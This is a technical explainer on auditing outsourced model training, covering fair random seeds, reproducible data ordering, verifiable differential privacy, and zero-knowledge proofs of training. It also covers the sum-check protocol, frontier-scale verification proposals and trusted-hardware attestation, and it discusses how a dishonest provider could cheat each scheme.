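As the client, the insurer can draw the seed itself and write it into the specification. This takes little effort, and the insurer has no reason to cheat itself. If the provider also prepares the data, it should commit to the dataset before it sees the seed. Otherwise it can work out where each letter will fall and plant letters accordingly. This method works less well when the two sides may later blame each other. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for proving private training, warns that an auditor who picks the randomness could bias the training and then accuse the provider.

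**A joint seed.** The two sides can instead make the seed together:

1. The provider picks a random number *k* and sends the client a commitment to it.
2. The client picks a random number *r* and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider reveals *k*, and the client checks it against the commitment.
4. Both compute the seed *s* = *k* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

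If *k* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, the seed is 1101. The seed is random as long as either side picked its number at random, so each side only has to trust itself. Step 3 is the weak point, because the provider knows the seed as soon as *r* arrives. If it doesn't like the result, it can claim its machine crashed and ask to start again. With ten fresh starts, the provider has about a 10% chance of getting an outcome that has a 1% chance on each try. The contract should treat a refusal to reveal *k* as a failed audit.

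A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. One example is drand, whose operators produce each number jointly so that no single operator can predict it. The insurer and the provider could agree to use the first number published after noon on a certain day as the seed. Anyone can check the seed later, but they have to trust that not too many of the operators are colluding. The parties must also specify in advance exactly which number they will use, because drand's quicknet network publishes one every three seconds, and a provider that could choose any number from a ten-minute period would have 200 seeds to try.

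**A published rule.** Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), *c* )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and *c* is a 32-bit number. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, and therefore the order of the whole dataset. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that accounts for the same weights. It also prevents a provider from designing examples to push the model in a chosen direction at a particular step, because the provider doesn't know what the weights will be when each example comes up.

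However, Choi and colleagues let the provider choose *c* so that it can run several experiments on the same data. This gives the provider about 4.3 billion possible seeds to choose from. Suppose it wants ten particular letters to come late in an epoch, when they may have more influence on the finished model. A random order puts at least eight of them in the last twentieth of the epoch about once in 620 million tries, so a provider that searched every value of *c* could expect to find about seven such orders. The insurer can prevent this by choosing *c* itself. The rule also requires all the data in advance, which excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.

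For an ordinary fine-tuning job, a seed chosen by the client is enough. The other methods are more useful when someone besides the client has to believe the result.

### How Open-1B uses one seed

The whole training run of the Open-1B model follows from a single seed, 42. The seed has to give the same random numbers on every machine, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the same seed gives different numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU, because each comes with its own generator. On an Nvidia GPU, the numbers also depend on how the software divides the work.

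Their solution is a counter-based generator. An ordinary generator changes its internal state after each draw, so every number depends on the draws before it. A counter-based generator computes each number directly from the seed and a position:

number at position *i* = f(seed, *i*)

An auditor can compute the millionth random number without computing the first 999,999, and a GPU can compute the numbers in any order. Open-1B used no dropout, so it needed random numbers mainly for the starting weights.

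Three more generators, which all depend on the same seed, determine the order of the data. One picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code. Another shuffles the files within each source, and the third shuffles the documents within each file. The software joins the documents into one long text and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens.

It divides the windows among the GPUs only after that. With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 gets windows 5, 53, 101 and so on, while with 24 it gets windows 5, 29, 53. Window 53 contains the same text either way. With a conventional data loader, changing the number of GPUs changes the order of the data, so an auditor with one GPU could not easily reconstruct what a cluster of 48 had processed.

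Anyone can check that Open-1B's data order follows from the seed 42, but not how Gensyn chose that seed. Programmers often use 42 as a joke, so a search for a favourable seed seems unlikely. However, a developer could keep the same seed and search for a favourable order by renaming the data sources, because the generators that shuffle files and documents also use a hash of each source's name.

### Restarts and failed attempts

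Long runs often crash, but restarting them does not have to give the provider another chance to choose the random numbers. Open-1B's checkpoints included the number of documents already used from each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and any partly filled window, so the run continued with the same data in the same order after each restart. If the insurer's provider restarts with a new seed instead, it gets another chance to choose, even if only the last few steps are left.

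Abandoning a run is sometimes justified. Donaghy and colleagues describe an earlier run in which the gradients slowly grew after about 116 billion tokens. They traced this to the zero gradients from their 8-bit attention code and changed the recipe before training the released model. Nothing suggests that they chose among runs for any other reason, but the released run's hashes can't show how many other runs there were.

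A client can ask the provider to log every attempt before it starts, with the time, the specification and a commitment to the seed. If the provider picks its own seeds, the log is weak evidence, because the provider can train 200 models in private, then log only the best one's seed and repeat that run. The log is much more useful if the client issues each seed only after the provider has logged the attempt. The provider can't have tried that seed earlier, so the number of seeds issued limits the number of tries. With three seeds, an outcome that has a 1% chance per seed has at most a 3% chance of appearing. The provider could still finish a run, dislike the model and report a crash, so the client should count every seed it issues as a try.

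### Randomness for the audit

The parties should fix the random seed for training before the run, so that the provider can't choose among possible seeds. They need a separate seed to select which steps to audit, because that seed must stay unknown until the provider has sealed its record.

A public beacon works well for choosing which training steps to check. In the full version of ReplayAudit, the auditor takes the first number that the drand beacon publishes after the record is sealed, hashes it with the last link in the record, and uses the result to choose the steps. Xia and colleagues tried this on a very small run of 20 steps. The method selected steps 6, 7 and 13, and the audit caught a forged update at step 7. Their test on a 7-billion-parameter model used random numbers from the auditor's own machine, which is simpler but gives outsiders no way to confirm that the auditor chose fairly.

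The auditor must accept only one seal, and must do so before the beacon publishes its number. If a 200-step run has ten bad steps and the auditor draws ten steps at random, the draw misses all the bad ones 59% of the time. If the provider could prepare three seals that differed only in a salt, and choose which to submit after seeing the beacon's number, it would have a 93% chance of finding one whose draw missed every bad step.

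### Privacy noise

Sometimes the client needs proof that the provider drew random numbers fairly but must not learn the numbers. This happens with differential privacy, a way of limiting how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. For every set of possible outcomes *S*,

Pr(model in *S*, trained on *D*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(model in *S*, trained on *D*′) + δ

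A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual training method shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a limit *C*, adds random noise *z* to the sum and divides by the batch size *B*:

noisy gradient = (sum of shrunken gradients + *z*) / *B*

Each entry of *z* comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ sets the strength of the noise. Because noise makes the model less accurate, a provider may be tempted to use less of it or to search for a random seed whose noise reduces accuracy less.

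The noise also has to stay secret, because anyone who knows it can subtract it. If one entry of the sum is 3 and the noise is −5, the result is −2, which reveals little to anyone who doesn't know the −5. The insurer already has its own letters, so it could safely know the noise. But if five insurers pool their letters and may not read each other's, each wants proof that the noise was fair, and none of them should learn the noise itself.

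*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box tests of a finished model cannot verify that its training algorithm satisfies any guarantee of differential privacy. Attacks on a model can only show that ε is at least a certain size. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite a case in which attacks showed that ε was at least 1.6, while the theoretical upper limit was 8.

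**Proofs with a joint seed.** *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) defines proofs that the noise added to answers to database queries is fair. Shamsabadi and colleagues extended the idea to training. Their seed, *k* ⊕ *r*, combines the provider's random number *k* with the auditor's random number *r*. The provider commits to *k*, and the auditor signs a hash of *r* and that commitment. After training, the provider gives a zero-knowledge proof that all the batches and noise came from this seed. The auditor never learns *k*, so it can't work out the noise.

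The proof also has to cover the conversion of evenly distributed random numbers into normally distributed ones. For two numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂ between 0 and 1, the formula is

noise = σ*C* · √(−2 ln *u*₁) · cos(2π*u*₂)

This is trivial in ordinary software but takes a lot of computation inside a cryptographic proof. In the main test, 225 training steps took about 100 hours and gave 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with ε = 0.55. The test covered only a simple classifier, which used features from a network already trained on public images.

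**Proofs without an auditor.** *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auditor's number with a hash of the provider's own commitment, the dataset's Merkle root and the position in the run. Each step then has its own seed, and anyone can check the proof. Proofs covering 20 batches took less than five milliseconds to check. Producing them took 53 seconds for a network with about 100,000 parameters and 86 minutes for one with 11 million. At that rate, a proof of 100,000 steps would take about 300 days for the larger network, and the insurer's model has over 700 times as many parameters. These times are for a single processor core, so more hardware would shorten them.

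Removing the auditor makes it easier for the provider to search for a lucky seed. Before publishing anything, the provider can try many values of *k* and compute the seeds each one produces. The commitment proposed by Abdolmaleki and colleagues only stops the provider from changing *k* after publication, although they argue that it prevents this search. They also recommend logging the commitment publicly before training, adding a beacon's number to the hash and allowing one proof per training run. The beacon's number should come after the commitment, and somebody still has to limit how many runs the provider may register.

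**Noise from a trusted processor.** *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a much faster method, in which a trusted area of the provider's processor picks the seeds. The GPU receives the order of the batches at the start. At each step, the trusted area waits until the GPU has submitted its gradient, then secretly decides whether to recheck the step and releases the seed for the noise. If the GPU had the noise earlier, the provider could cancel it by subtracting it from the gradient in advance. The provider learns the noise afterwards, but it already has the data that the noise protects. The auditor receives only a certificate.

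With a 10% chance of rechecking each step, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the time of ordinary private training on several GPT-2 and RoBERTa language models. A provider that cheated on 50 steps would be caught 99.5% of the time, but one that cheated on only seven would escape 48% of the time. By the worst-case formula in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, seven bad steps in a run like the insurer's could multiply ε by about 13,000, which leaves no meaningful privacy guarantee. The attacks in the experiments caused no measurable extra leakage, but they were meant to make the model more accurate, and a provider that wanted to expose one particular customer would choose its seven steps differently.

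## Cryptographic proofs of training

Replays and second runs require someone other than the provider to repeat part of the training, and this person usually sees the training data and the model. With a cryptographic proof, the provider does the extra work instead. The provider publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights, together with a short proof that the agreed training procedure leads from one to the other. The auditor can check the proof in seconds or less. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the statement is true.

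A proof that covers every training step would catch a backdoor confined to seven steps as reliably as it would catch 40,000 skipped steps, but producing one takes a great deal of computation. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which proving that a neural network's answer was computed correctly took at least 10,000 times as much work as computing the answer. Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the gradients and the optimizer.

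### Freivalds' check

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication. Fortunately, checking a matrix product is much easier than computing one, thanks to a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose the provider claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry of C should be 50. To find out whether C is right, the auditor picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies it through both sides:

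B·r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A·(B·r) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

C·r = (19 + 44, 43 + 102) = (63, 145)

If C were the true product, the last two lines would agree. They differ, so C is wrong. The auditor would have missed the error with *r* = (1, 0), which ignores the second column. But if the auditor does all the arithmetic modulo a prime *p* and picks each entry of *r* uniformly at random from the *p* possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a prime of about two billion. The provider must not know *r* before it commits to C.

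Directly multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications, fewer by a factor of 1,365.

Rounding can make the check reject correct work. Suppose A is the row (1, 1), B has rows (256, −256) and (1, 0), and *r* = (1, 1). In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so an honest provider reports C = (256, −256), and C·r is 0. But B·r is (0, 1), so A·(B·r) is 1. The two results differ because the numbers are added in different orders. The check also requires the auditor to have all three matrices, so it can't be used when the model is secret.

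### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a provider prove the value of a long sum to an auditor who does almost none of the adding. It first turns the list of numbers into a polynomial. Take the four numbers 3, 1, 4 and 5, and label them (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomial

f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y + 3xy

gives the right number at each label, and also has values everywhere else, such as f(6, 4) = 73. The provider claims that the four numbers add up to 13, and the two sides proceed as follows:

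1. The provider adds over *y* only and sends the result, g₁(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 5x. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 4 + 9 = 13.
2. The auditor picks a random value for *x*, say 6, and computes g₁(6) = 34. The provider now has to show that f(6, 0) + f(6, 1) = 34.
3. The provider sends g₂(y) = f(6, y) = 9 + 16y. The auditor checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 9 + 25 = 34.
4. The auditor picks a random value for *y*, say 4, and computes g₂(4) = 73. It then checks that f(6, 4) really is 73.

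Suppose the provider claims 14 instead. It then has to send a false line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14, such as 4 + 6*x*. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random *x* almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim. In this example, it would have to defend 40 when the true value is 34. The same thing happens in each round until the last check exposes the false claim. The provider's chance of avoiding detection is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the number of values the auditor can choose from. Many systems use about 2²⁵⁴ values, which makes the chance negligible.

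A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. Each entry of a matrix product is itself a sum, so the protocol can check a whole product at one random combination of rows and columns:

C(u, v) = sum over k of A(u, k) · B(k, v)

For matrices of size 4,096, this takes 12 rounds. At the end, the auditor needs one value of each polynomial for A, B and C. It gets these through polynomial commitments, which work like the hashes in a sealed record but also let the provider prove the committed polynomial's value at a single point without revealing anything else. Messages in the intermediate rounds would leak some information, so zero-knowledge versions hide those too.

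The auditor doesn't have to be online. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider obtains each "random" choice by hashing everything it has sent so far. The provider can't predict the hash before fixing its messages, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

### Encoding a training step in integers

These protocols need exact arithmetic, so they use a finite field, in which all numbers are whole and the computer keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. Addition is then exact in any order. To represent fractions, the provider multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.5 becomes 500.

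Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the provider has to divide the product by the scale once. The way it rounds matters a great deal in training. If a gradient is 0.08 and the learning rate is 0.01, the update is 80 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.8 in scaled units. Rounding down gives zero, and the model doesn't learn anything from that example. ZkAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, rounds to the nearest whole number instead, which improved accuracy by up to 11%. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, the provider supplies a remainder *r* such that

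2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 18/5, *b* is 4 and *r* is 1, since 36 + 5 = 40 + 1. The proof needs only multiplication, addition and a check that *r* is in range, with no division.

Integer arithmetic can easily lose information when computing softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose two scores lead to the values 0.5 and 1, which softmax should turn into 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale of 1,000, the values become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1. ZkAudit scales the values a second time before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

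Other functions can't be written as a few additions and multiplications. One is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the provider supply the absolute value *z*′ of each input and a sign *s*, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Then

input = z′ · (2s − 1), output = z′ · s

An input of −7 has *z*′ = 7 and *s* = 0, so its output is 0. The same *s* determines whether the gradient passes through.

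For more complicated functions, systems use a public table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table. If the pairs used are encoded as *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the table's pairs as *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the proof checks at a random point β that

1/(β + s₁) + 1/(β + s₂) + … = m₁/(β + t₁) + m₂/(β + t₂) + …

where *m*ⱼ counts how often the provider used pair *j*. A pair missing from the table would almost certainly make the two sides differ. Both sides are sums, so the sum-check protocol can handle them. For softmax, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, split each input into five digits and look up each digit in its own table of 65,536 entries. A single table for the whole range would be impossibly large.

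### Chaining proofs over many steps

The insurer needs to know that all 100,000 steps were correct and that each one started where the previous one ended. The simplest way is to prove each step separately and check that the commitment at the end of each step matches the one at the start of the next. However, the auditor would then have 100,000 proofs to verify.

Sun and colleagues stack similar computations from different layers and steps and prove them together. The proofs don't have to follow the order of training because the provider has already committed to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU. Proving 10,000 stacked matrix products takes only a few more rounds than proving one, and the commitments are roughly 100 times smaller in total than if the provider committed to each product separately.

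*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines proofs recursively. Each step's proof contains hashes of the training state before and after the step, and that state includes AdamW's running averages. The provider then proves that it has checked two neighbouring proofs and that the final hash in the first matches the initial hash in the second. This new proof replaces the other two. Combining 100,000 proofs in pairs takes 17 levels, and the last proof covers the whole run.

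The chain also links each batch to the dataset. The provider can draw batches from a public seed, so that anyone can work out which examples belong in each one, or keep the selection secret and prove only that every example came from the committed dataset. The provider can also prove that it kept to quotas, for example that no more than 5% of the letters in an epoch came from one branch office.

### The main systems and their costs

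Early proofs of training covered very simple models. Srivastava and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, for one pass over 262,144 examples with 1,024 features each. Training and proving took 72 seconds, and the proof was 350 megabytes.

Sun and colleagues moved on to neural networks the same year. For an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, their system proved each update in less than a second. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, handled a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11, also with 10 million parameters. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step, according to *zkLLMPoT*. The two times are not comparable, because Kaizen's proof for each step also covers all the steps before it. The proof therefore stays at about 1.4 megabytes however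 long the run is.

The newer systems prove different things too:

| System | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | one training step on one image, for the small classifier MobileNet v2 | 47.5 to 328.3 s | 0.01 s |
| Liao and colleagues | one LoRA step on one text, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
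| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | a whole LoRA run on texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | under 0.2 s for the final proof |
| *zkLLMPoT* | the score of a finished model, without any training steps | 41 to 59 s for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 131 s for 13 billion | under 0.5 s |

Each extra binary digit of numerical precision roughly doubles ZkAudit's proving time, because the lookup tables double in size. Its researchers put the lowest cost of a complete audit at $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The system keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.

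The system by Liao and colleagues, later renamed VeriLoRA, comes closest to the insurer's job. Its proof covers the model's predictions, the gradients and the update of the LoRA add-on. The commitments for one step take up 136 to 233 megabytes. But that step uses only one text, while the insurer trains on 32 per step. If a batch of 32 took 32 times as long, proving all 100,000 steps would take 28 to 81 years on a single A100, or 10 to 30 days on 1,000 GPUs.

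The insurer could save most of this by combining proofs with spot checks. The provider would seal its record as usual, and the auditor would ask for proofs of a random 1% of the steps. These proofs would take between 103 and 297 days on one A100, or one to three days on 100 of them. The auditor would never see the letters or the model, but it would again have only a 7% chance of catching a backdoor confined to seven steps.

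*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much more encouraging times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At that rate, proving the insurer's run one step at a time would take 19 to 36 days, or less if the provider proved several steps at once. The final proof would be only 4 to 6 megabytes. However, the proving time per step depends on the sizes of the frozen base model and the add-on, and on how much of the calculation the proof covers. The insurer should ask for a trial on its own 8-billion-parameter model before relying on these figures.

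*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) proves only a finished model's score, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test texts, so it can't tune the model to those texts. The published times cover only the model's main operations, not a complete proof.

The insurer probably doesn't need secrecy at all, since it owns the letters and receives the weights. Proofs are more useful when the base model is closed, or when several insurers pool letters that they can't show one another. In those cases the main alternative is trusted hardware, which is much faster but requires trusting the chip maker.

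### The case for proofs at the frontier

All the training proofs in the table replace floating-point numbers with integers, and none comes near the size of a leading company's training run. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that neither limit is fundamental. They want governments to be able to check claims about large training runs, such as the total amount of computation, without seeing the model. Their proposal works like this:

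1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step.
2. During training, the GPUs perform their operations in a repeatable way and hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device controlled by the auditor hashes the messages that pass between machines.
3. Once the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor reveals a random seed that determines which parts of which steps to check.
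4. The developer reruns the chosen parts on its GPUs and gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly.
5. The program checks that the results match the earlier hashes, then recomputes a random sample of them exactly as the GPU did, including the rounding.

The virtual machine recomputes only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product instead of repeating the whole step, so the proof takes roughly 100,000 times less computation than if it recomputed them all. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. The protection is much weaker for smaller changes. In an example from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one product has 33.6 million entries, and the sample has a 0.014% chance of including a single wrong entry. They acknowledge that they have no theorem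 for changes affecting less than 1% of the entries.

The device between the machines matters because the developer produces all the other evidence itself. Without an independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. But the device can't record traffic between GPUs inside one machine, so it would record nothing if the insurer's provider did the whole job on a single eight-GPU server.

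The estimated costs are for a $100 million run of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable GPU operations | 1.6% to 8.2% more training time | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% more training time | estimated for optimised software |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes | calculated |
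| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | estimated |
| All checks in a run of 100,000 steps | about $326,000 | estimated |

The first row is encouraging for anyone who wants to replay training, with or without proofs, because repeatable operations added only 1.6% overhead on texts of 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues measured 49.9% on a model of about the same size. The training jobs were different, but the choice of software may also explain part of the gap, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues selected repeatable routines one by one instead of switching on PyTorch's general deterministic mode. The problem remains when GPUs in one machine split each layer between them, because the repeatable ways of adding up their results reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

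The proving costs are much less certain. They are based on a GPU handling a million elementary equations per second, which the researchers say may be optimistic. They also depend on how many such equations are needed for one multiplication and addition, which the researchers put at about 90, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. The researchers have not yet built the proof system. They list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years.

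Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider back-propagation, the calculation of the gradients, the riskiest of these problems. Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, proved this calculation inside a virtual machine with fixed-point numbers. Nobody has yet done so for a language model with even a million parameters while matching the GPU's floating-point results bit for bit. If that is impossible, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to redesign the protocol.

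The proposal also checks only a sample of the training run. The $326,000 pays for checks of ten complete steps out of 100,000 and 10,600 smaller checks of single operations or groups of layers. Sampling suits claims about large quantities. A developer that secretly trained on twice the declared data would have to use undeclared examples about half the time, so seven random checks of the inputs would catch it with 99% probability. With 10% extra data, the auditor would need 49 checks. Sampling would probably miss tampering with only a few steps.

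GPUs occasionally return wrong results without warning, and a run of this size would probably have between 100 and 1,000 such errors. An auditor who found one in an honest developer's run could not easily tell it from deliberate tampering.

### Proofs for approximate arithmetic

Recomputing rounded operations one at a time takes a lot of computation. Applying the sum-check protocol directly to floating-point numbers and allowing for small differences would take much less, but the argument that the protocol catches false claims would no longer hold. Suppose a provider claims a sum that is too high by 1. In the first round, it can send a polynomial that exceeds the true one by *x*, because the differences at 0 and 1 add up to 1. If the auditor picks *x* = 0.1, the error shrinks to 0.1. In exact arithmetic, the final check will still detect this error. If the auditor accepts small differences,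 a few lucky rounds could bring the error below the tolerance.

Bitan and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 how to limit this shrinkage in the sum-check protocol. In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extended the result to whole computations made up of layers of additions and multiplications. If *y* is the claimed output and C(x) is what exact arithmetic would give, their protocol guarantees that

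an honest provider always passes if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀

any provider fails with probability at least 1 − ε if |y − C(x)| > Δ

Here Δ is the largest error the auditor will accept, and Δ₀ is a smaller limit that the protocol calculates from it. To make this work, the auditor picks its random values from the unit circle in the complex numbers, so that multiplying by them doesn't change the size of an error. The protocol also sets its tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays above the tolerance in every layer.

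This removes the need to convert the computation to integers. The provider and the auditor can each round in their own way, and the proof still limits how far the result can be from the exact one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had already suggested that an approach based on Bitan and colleagues' work could make their own proofs 10 to 100 times more efficient.

The result is still theoretical. The number of digits the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and even a single training step involves hundreds of sequential operations. The 16-bit arithmetic used to train most models would provide far too few digits. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors between Δ₀ and Δ, and a provider can still make deliberate changes smaller than Δ, as it can in a replay with a tolerance.

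### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't rule out a mistake in the specification. If somebody typed a learning rate of 0.002 instead of 0.0002, the provider can follow the instructions, ruin the model and still produce a valid proof. The insurer also has to check that the commitments in the proof match its own letters, the agreed base model and the delivered file. Unless the insurer controlled the seeds, the proof also can't show how many others the provider tried.

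**The encoding may contain errors.** A proof shows only that the provider's numbers satisfy a list of equations, and the equations may allow more than the programmer intended. Suppose the system uses remainders modulo 101 and proves the whole-number division 17/5 with the equation

17 = 5·b + r

The right answer is *b* = 3 and *r* = 2. But *b* = 64 and *r* = 0 also satisfy the equation, because 5 × 64 = 320, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101. The system has to check separately that *b* is small enough that the product doesn't wrap around. *ZKBoost* warns that a dishonest provider can exploit missing checks like this to make a wrongly trained model look valid, and reports that earlier proofs of training had similar gaps. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, found and fixed a flaw in a proof for linear regression.

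Developers may also want to remove checks, because checks slow down the proof. Xue and colleagues built a tool that finds unnecessary checks, and it cut proving time by 33% on average in circuits for neural networks' answers. Removing checks by hand is risky, because two checks may each be unnecessary only while the other remains. Removing both would allow forged proofs, which an auditor would not notice because it sees only the proof. The insurer therefore depends on whoever wrote and reviewed the encoding, much as a client of RepOps depends on Gensyn's library.

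Some proof systems also need public parameters generated from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. One version of ZkAudit uses parameters that more than 75 people generated together, and it is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret. Another version needs no such setup.

**A proof of training in fixed-point (integer) arithmetic doesn't cover a model trained in bfloat16.** The provider must either train in the integer format and deliver that model, or prove that the integer and bfloat16 versions stay close. Training in integers often loses little accuracy. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, perplexity rose by 2% to 3%, and *ZKBoost* stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training. But the insurer would be buying a slightly different model from the one it would get elsewhere.

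Proving closeness raises the problem of tolerances again. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* accepts each updated number if it is within an agreed margin for rounding and for its approximations of functions such as softmax. According to the paper, loose margins weaken the guarantee. Small deliberate changes could also add up, as they can in a replay.

**A proof of training may leave out important facts about the data.** Poisoned letters pass, as they do in a replay, because the provider trained on exactly the dataset it committed to. The proof also doesn't show whether the provider had the right to use the data. In Sharma's example, a bank suspects a technology company of training a model on stolen customer records but can't publish the records to prove it. In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits to its records before training, and the company's proof shows which training examples appear among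 them. This adds about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per example.

The tests covered linear and logistic regression with at most 23 features, and proving each training step took about three seconds. Sharma also leaves a gap in the protocol, which commits to the training data once by column, for the proof of training, and once by row, for the comparison with the bank's records. The protocol doesn't check that the two commitments contain the same data, so a dishonest company could train on the stolen records and submit harmless ones for comparison.

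Even a flawless comparison can only show where data came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, the insurer can have proof that every sample reply came from its own archive, but the replies may still be wrong.

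## Trusted components on the provider's side

A cryptographic proof of the insurer's 100,000 training steps could take a single GPU decades to produce. The provider can produce evidence with far less computation if its machine contains a component that the provider can't tamper with. This component either runs the training or checks it, then signs a statement about what happened. It may be a protected area of a processor, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), or a program that is very hard to reverse-engineer. In both cases, the insurer has to trust whoever made the component.

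### How attestation works

Current server TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs running as if on their own computer. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the provider's software from reading or changing it. Recent Nvidia GPUs can be included in the protected area.

Attestation is how a distant client finds out what is running there. For the insurer it could go like this:

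1. The insurer reviews the training program and works out the hash that the virtual machine should have when it starts.
2. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and the result is called the measurement.
3. The insurer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, the measurement, the firmware version and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.
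4. The GPU signs a report of its own, using a key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory.
5. The insurer checks that certificates from the chip makers cover both signing keys, and that the measurement and firmware versions are the expected ones. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that does this by comparing the reports with a list of known good values.
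6. If everything matches, the insurer sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts its letters.
7. After the last training step, the program hashes the final weights and signs the hash with its private key.

The hardware attests only to the software loaded at the start. The training program has to do the rest, including checking the hashes of the letters and the base model. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, stresses that attestation doesn't show that the code is correct. If the program resets AdamW's averages by mistake, the insurer still gets a valid signature on a badly trained model.

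A client can rely on the signatures only as far as it can trust the companies behind them. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a client of AMD's system trusts AMD not to have built a backdoor into the chip, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. Outsiders can't easily check this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined Nvidia's GPU protection in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and encountered proprietary components and undocumented functions.

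The client also has to trust the company that physically holds the machine not to attack the hardware. In most clouds, the same company runs the software outside the protected area, so the client has to trust it with the hardware even though the design doesn't trust it as the software's operator.

### Protecting the whole run or only the checks

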